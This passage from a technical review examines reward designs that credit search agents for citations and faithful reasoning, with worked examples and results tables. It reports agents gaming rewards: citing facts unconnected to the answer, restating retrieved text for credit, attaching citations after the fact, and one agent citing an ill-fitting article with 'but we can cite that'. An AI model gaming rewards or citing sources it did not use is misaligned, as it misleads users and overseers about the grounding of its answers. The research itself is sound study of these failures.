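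Another possible cause is the number of citations in a report. Onweller and colleagues note that the OpenAI models cited most and had lower citation support than the Claude models. In a much larger audit, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 761,495 citations from ten commercial models and judged that 30.6% misrepresented their sources. However, the rate was lower in answers with more than twenty citations (28.2%) than in answers with one to five (33.7%).

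Those groups may contain different mixtures of models, but a comparison of two models from one company also suggests that the number of citations has little effect on the failure rate. Claude Sonnet gave 12.7 citations per answer and Claude Haiku gave 5.3, yet their failure rates were 13.1% and 12.3%. However, longer citation lists included more unsuitable sources, such as blogs cited on medical questions.

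Errors passed between agents are a problem in systems like AI-Q, where at least 15% of the final errors began before the last stage. But they probably don't explain the results of the depth test, because a single agent seems to have done both the searching and the writing.

None of these audits can isolate the effect of answer-only training. In the depth test, each model had the same training at 2 calls as at 150, so differences in training can't explain the fall. Training could still explain why a model cites badly after a long search, if its reward never penalised it for doing so. Comparisons between versions can't isolate the effect either, since more than the reward may have changed.

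Seo and colleagues found that the company behind a model accounted for 88% of the variation in how accurately the models represented their sources. They attribute this mainly to the companies' search systems, but models from the same company are probably also trained similarly. An outside researcher could rule out the other three explanations by giving two versions of a model the same pages and requiring the same number of citations. Only the company could then change the training reward while keeping everything else the same.

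## Adding citations to the reward

An answer-only reward gives a correct answer the same credit whatever page it cites. To fix this, several teams have made the reward depend on the citations as well, often improving the answers too. But most of their rewards check only whether the cited source supports the answer, and a model can pass that check without having used the source.

### The rubric reward

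Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of their search agent with what they call a citation-aware rubric reward. The rubric is a list of facts that a complete answer should establish. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent has to find. The reward then takes three steps:

1. A judge model reads the agent's final response and notes the name it gives for each placeholder. A fact stays in the running only if the response names everything in it.
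2. A program collects the text that the agent saw from the pages it cites, up to 20 pages. The judge model then decides whether this text supports each remaining fact, with the names filled in.
3. Starting from the answer, a program follows the links between names and supported facts. Facts that it can't reach don't count.

The limit of 20 pages keeps an agent from raising its score by citing everything it has seen. The table applies the steps to an invented response to a simplified version of the question about the Canadian road. The agent never names the bus depot in this response.

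| Fact | Everything named | Supported | Connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital is in Kingston | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kingston has a bus depot | No | Not checked | No |
| The depot gives access to Highway 401 | No | Not checked | No |
| The scenic road was once part of Highway 401 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The St. Lawrence Parks Commission took over the road | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rubric score is the share of all facts that pass every step, which is 2/5 here. The hospital fact has a good source, but without the depot, nothing links it to the answer.

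The full reward combines this score with the usual one for a correct answer:

$$R = (1 - \alpha)\,R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{answer}}\,\hat{R}_{\text{rubric}}$$

*R*_answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight on citations, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.3. The hat on the rubric score means they divide it by the highest score in the group, so the best-documented rollout gets full citation credit even if it supports only a few facts. Because *R*_answer appears in both terms, a wrong answer gets zero reward, however well the agent documents it.

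Four of the eight rollouts in the earlier group were correct, and two of those four cited a page that supported the answer. Suppose those two get full citation credit and the other two get none. The mean reward is then 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.44.

| Rollouts | Answer | Citation credit | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Full | 1.0 | +1.31 |
| 2 | Correct | None | 0.7 | +0.63 |
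| 4 | Wrong | Not counted | 0 | −0.97 |

All four correct rollouts had an advantage of +1 under the answer-only reward. Training still makes the badly cited answers more likely, but only about half as strongly as the well-cited ones. If the model is equally likely to cite either kind of page after a correct answer, the average push towards the supporting page is no longer zero:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.31 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.63 \approx 0.17$$

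The difference is larger on questions the agent always answers correctly. If all eight answers are correct, the agent learns nothing from an answer-only reward. With the rubric reward, if four of the eight get full citation credit and four get none, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, so the agent can keep learning to cite from these questions.

### What the rubric reward changed

With citations in the reward, the larger agent answered 17.9% of BrowseComp questions correctly at a limit of 64,000 tokens, compared with 16.0% after answer-only training. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 24.8%, almost six points higher than the answer-only agent at the same limit. Across the four question sets, its average gain over answer-only training was 2.6 points at 64,000 tokens and 6.0 at 128,000. The smaller agent's average gains were 5.1 and 8.0 points.

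The agent's citations supported 6.6 of the 10.1 facts in an average question, up from 5.3 with the answer-only reward. Of those supported facts, 5.2 connected to the answer, up from 4.0. The agent cited 4.3 pages per question instead of 3.5. It searched more as training went on, whereas the answer-only agent learned to search less.

The citation scores use the same kind of rubric the agent was trained on, so they show that it learned what the reward measured. The accuracy scores are more independent, since a different model graded the answers and citations didn't affect the grade. On long research reports, a third model also scored the rubric-trained agent higher, at 42.0 against 39.3.

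Both agents gave the same correct answer to the Canadian question, but the answer-only agent stopped after 21 rounds without identifying the city. The rubric-trained agent took 41 rounds, identified Kingston, and cited a page for every clue, including a city bus timetable for the clue about the military school.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the reward for the smaller agent. The table shows the agent's average accuracy over the four sets of questions at 128,000 tokens.

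| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3% |
| Answer-only reward (weight 0) | 28.7% |
| Rubric reward, weight 0.1 | 30.8% |
| Rubric reward, weight 0.3 | 36.6% |
| Rubric reward, weight 0.5 | 32.4% |
| Weight 0.3, without the naming step | 34.3% |
| Weight 0.3, without the connection step | 31.9% |
| Weight 0.3, with citation credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weight of 0.5 distracts the agent from finding the answer. In the group of eight, that weight would cut the advantage of a correct but badly cited answer to +0.30. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

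Without the connection step, agents learned to game the reward by finding people or places that fitted a single fact but had nothing to do with the answer.

Giving citation credit to wrong answers was worse than giving no citation credit at all. Early in training, many rollouts exceed the length limit and few are correct, so the average reward is low. Suppose that of eight rollouts, one is correct and gets a reward of 1, one is wrong but well documented and gets 0.3, and the other six get 0. The mean is about 0.16, so the wrong answer has a normalized advantage of +0.41 and training makes it more likely.

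Part of the problem may be that a response can have the wrong names and still have citations that support its claims. For example, an agent that picks the wrong spy can still find pages that support many facts about that spy. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method called E-GRPO, which gives wrong answers credit only for finding the correct hidden names. It scored slightly higher than answer-only training in three of four comparisons, so giving credit to wrong answers isn't always harmful.

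### Rewarding faithful reasoning

Zhou and colleagues, whose *Beyond Correctness* compared what agents write in their reasoning with what they do, turned two of their tests into a reward called VERITAS. They added it to Search-R1's usual reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{results}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

*R*_results measures whether the agent's reasoning after a search uses what the search returned. It is scored by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's judgments matched a human's in 91 of 100 cases. *R*_reasoning measures whether the final answer appears in the last stretch of reasoning. The researchers did not add a reward for search queries that follow from the reasoning, because the agents already did well on that.

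| Reward | Answer accuracy | Reasoning uses the results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1% | 61% | 81% |
| With credit for using the results | 44.7% | 70% | 87% |
| With credit for the answer in the reasoning | 43.9% | 65% | 87% |
| With both | 44.5% | 69% | 87% |

The accuracy gain is small but probably real. Three separate training runs with credit for using the results scored 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%.

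The gain in faithfulness is less certain, because the same model supplied the reward and scored the reasoning in this test. An agent could have learned to write reasoning that this model scores highly.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to more accurate answers, but their scores on individual question sets don't follow that pattern. On Natural Questions, the share of reasoning that used the results rose the most, from 76% to 93%, while accuracy rose by less than half a point. On 2Wiki, accuracy rose the most, from 38.1% to 42.3%, but the faithfulness score rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%. The extra reward may have improved accuracy in some other way, such as by giving the agent more feedback on each attempt.

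The timing of the reward also mattered. Zhou and colleagues trained with the answer reward alone for the first pass through the data, then phased in the faithfulness rewards over half a pass. When they gave credit from the start for using the results, the score for using them reached 77% instead of 70%, but accuracy fell to 43.3%. They describe this as gaming. Early on, an agent rarely finds the right answer, so it can raise its reward more easily by carefully restating what it has retrieved than by trying new ways to search. Training then reinforces that habit before the agent has learned to solve the questions.

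"Gaming" may be too strong, since accuracy was no lower than with the answer-only reward and nobody checked whether the extra faithfulness was fake. But the result shows that the two goals can compete. Weights above 0.05 also lowered accuracy.

VERITAS doesn't reward citations, and as Khan and Bhuyan point out, faithful reasoning doesn't guarantee faithful citations.

### Other rewards for sources

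Three other methods use different rewards. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ground-GRPO, *Towards Transparent RAG* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, and *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIPO.

| Method | What earns credit, besides a correct answer | Does the model name its sources? |
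|---|---|---|
| Ground-GRPO | Citing passages that support a correct statement | Yes, after each statement |
| TRACE | Listing exactly the passages marked as evidence in the dataset | Yes, before the answer |
| CIPO | Reasoning that depends on the search results | No |

Ground-GRPO has the strictest penalty for bad citations. A correct statement earns 0.5. If an entailment check finds that the cited passages support it, the model earns another 0.5, and if not, the model loses 0.5. A correct statement with a bad citation therefore earns nothing, the same as a wrong statement. After this stage, the model trains on a mixture of questions, including some that the passages can't answer, and earns credit for declining to answer those.

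Sim and colleagues report that after citation training, citation scores rose by an average of 16.4 points for models that answer directly and 11.3 points for models that reason first. Correctness didn't always improve. When Qwen3-4B answered ambiguous factual questions directly, its citation score rose by about five points but its correctness score fell from 62.5 to 51.3, so citation training can also move the two measures in opposite directions.

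The researchers then removed the penalty for bad citations. They report that the larger model's citation score dropped from 67.96 to 22.78 on one set of questions, but their results table lists 67.96 as the score for refusing unanswerable questions. That measure averages a score for answering and a score for refusing. Because 295 of the 1,000 questions are answerable, a model that answers everything scores 45.56 for answering and 0 for refusing, an average of exactly 22.78. The drop therefore shows that the model stopped refusing, not that its citations got worse.

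### Finding support after the answer

Ground-GRPO and the rubric reward both depend on the text of the response and the cited pages. If the model takes "Berlin" from a page in one rollout and from memory in another, the two responses can be identical and earn the same reward. The model can therefore raise its citation score just by getting better at post-hoc attribution.

Such a reward might still encourage the use of sources indirectly. Suppose a model gives a supporting citation 90% of the time when it reads a page before answering, and 60% of the time when it answers from memory. If both methods are equally accurate and the citation weight is 0.3, a correct answer from reading receives 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09 more reward on average. But this advantage shrinks as the model gets better at finding support for what it remembers, and disappears once both methods produce a supporting citation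 90% of the time.

In one rollout, the rubric-trained agent settled on an answer before choosing a citation for it. On the question about the spy and the journalist, one clue was that a spy had blown their cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent found an article about a spy whose cover was blown in Shanghai and at first took it as a match. It then noticed that the article described a meeting with an old acquaintance, wrote "but we can cite that", and cited it. The sentence in its response reported the article accurately, so the citation supported that sentence, but the article didn't fit the clue.

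Searching for support can also correct an answer. The rubric reward gives credit only if the final answer is right, so an agent benefits from giving up a guess when the pages contradict it. The accuracy gains fit this explanation, especially those at the longer limit, where the agent has room to check more clues. The agent may often revise its answer when a page contradicts it, but nobody has tested how often. Researchers could find out by changing a fact on the pages that the agent opens late in its search and checking whether the answer changes too.

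### Choosing the evidence before writing

In TRACE, the model has to name its sources before it writes, so it can't attach them to a finished text. It receives 10 to 20 passages, lists the numbers of the useful ones, writes an analysis based on them, and then gives a short answer. Ren and colleagues give one point each for the right format, a correct answer, and an exact match between the list and the passages marked as evidence. A partly correct list earns half a point. A response that is perfect on all three earns a bonus of 10, for a total of 13, while a correctly formatted response with the right answer but one passage missing from its list earns 2.5.

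With this reward, the evidence score of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA rose from 68% to 91%, and its answer accuracy rose from 48% to 63%. A version trained only for format and correct answers reached 53%.

Without the bonus, the evidence score collapsed while accuracy rose slightly:

| Training step | Answer accuracy | Evidence score | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58.4% | 86.2% | 99.4% |
| 50 | 58.8% | 81.9% | 95.6% |
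| 75 | 58.2% | 29.5% | 91.0% |
| 95 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 86.0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the bonus keeps the model from taking shortcuts. But a shortcut should raise the reward, and this model was still earning credit for its lists. Adding the three scores gives an average reward of about 2.44 at step 25 and 1.60 at step 95. Training was making the model worse at its own objective, which suggests that training had become unstable. Accuracy also improved by only ten questions out of 500.

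Since a single correct passage earns half a point, the evidence score of 13.6% after the collapse means that at most 27% of the lists contained any of the right passages. Yet the model answered as accurately as before, so its answers evidently didn't depend on its lists, even though it wrote the lists first. All the passages were still in the prompt, so the model could read any of them, whatever it had listed.

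Command R+ also lists passages before it answers, yet it still often followed the added words in the planting test. A model that has already memorized the answer can also choose passages that agree with it, which makes the list post-hoc attribution even though it comes first.

Zhao and colleagues' agents, trained on page images, also narrow down their evidence before answering. The reward gives credit for how much of the correct region the last crop keeps. A crop of the whole page would keep everything, so the reward separately gives credit for how tightly the final box fits the region. They report that the citation rewards raised answer accuracy by an average of 5.89%. But the earlier, wider images remain in the agent's history, so it can still answer from a part of the page outside the crop.

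A stricter design would remove the unselected passages before the model writes its answer. The answer then couldn't come from a passage the model hadn't chosen, though it could still come from memory.

### Credit for depending on the evidence

CIPO is the only one of these methods with a reward that directly tests whether the retrieved text influenced the model. After each search, the agent writes some reasoning and usually another query. Guo and colleagues calculate how likely the model was to write that text with the search results visible, then again with the results masked so that the model can't draw on them. The score is the average difference over the *m* tokens of the text, *y*:

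$$s = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\ln p(y \mid \text{results visible}) - \ln p(y \mid \text{results masked})\Big]$$

The score is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the results make every token twice as likely, and about zero if the model would have written the same thing from memory. Calculating it requires no extra rollouts or judge model and increases training time by 5% to 9%. Guo and colleagues combine the score with the usual credit for a correct answer.

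They then had a language model judge whether each rollout depended on evidence that supported the correct answer or on irrelevant evidence. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The answer score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
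| Dependence on results only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

Rewarding the model only for depending on retrieved text made it use more of everything it retrieved, including text that didn't help. Adding the answer reward eliminated most of its use of irrelevant text, because relying on the wrong passage tends to produce a wrong answer.

The gain in answer accuracy is probably smaller than the table suggests. The answer-only row has the same scores on all seven question sets as the paper's entry for Search-R1. When Guo and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO, it scored 0.429, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 0.075.

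The evidence for greater use of sources also comes from a weaker test than the reward. The reward changes what the model can see, but the judge reads only the finished rollout, so its verdict can't show whether the model would have written the same reasoning without the results.

Like tests that delete a passage, the score gives little credit to a model that already knows a fact, even if it would defer to the search results if the two disagreed. The score masks only the latest results, so a fact that also appeared in an earlier search may seem to have had no influence. A model could also raise its score by copying retrieved text into its reasoning without using it to reach the answer.

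CIPO's agents give short answers without citations, so the method can't show whether greater dependence on sources leads to more faithful citations. To reward citation faithfulness, a developer could mask each cited passage and measure how much less likely the cited sentence becomes. But if two passages contained the same fact, a sound citation to either might receive no reward.

### A penalty for following planted words

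Khan and Bhuyan propose including attribution in the reward, with a penalty based on their planting test. During training, a program could run the test on the model's answer and reduce the reward if the citation moved. An agent would have to repeat only its last step, not its search. With a penalty of 0.3, if the citations moved in two of the four correct rollouts in a group, the rewards would be 1.0 and 0.7, as in the rubric example.

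This penalty would discourage models from choosing citations by matching words. An entailment check can't detect word matching when the chosen passage also happens to support the claim. But a model could avoid the penalty by always citing the first passage, so the reward would also need to check for support. A model might also learn to recognise planted text, especially if it is always an unfinished phrase at the end of a passage, so the developer would have to vary where the text goes and how it is phrased.

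A model that passed the citation check without exploiting it could still be answering from memory. The penalty would make the model choose its sources more carefully, but its answers still might not depend on them.

Khan and Bhuyan haven't trained a model with the penalty. No one seems to have run the planting test or the value-substitution test on a model trained with the rubric reward, VERITAS, Ground-GRPO, TRACE or CIPO. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since Khan and Bhuyan compared four models on free cloud hardware.
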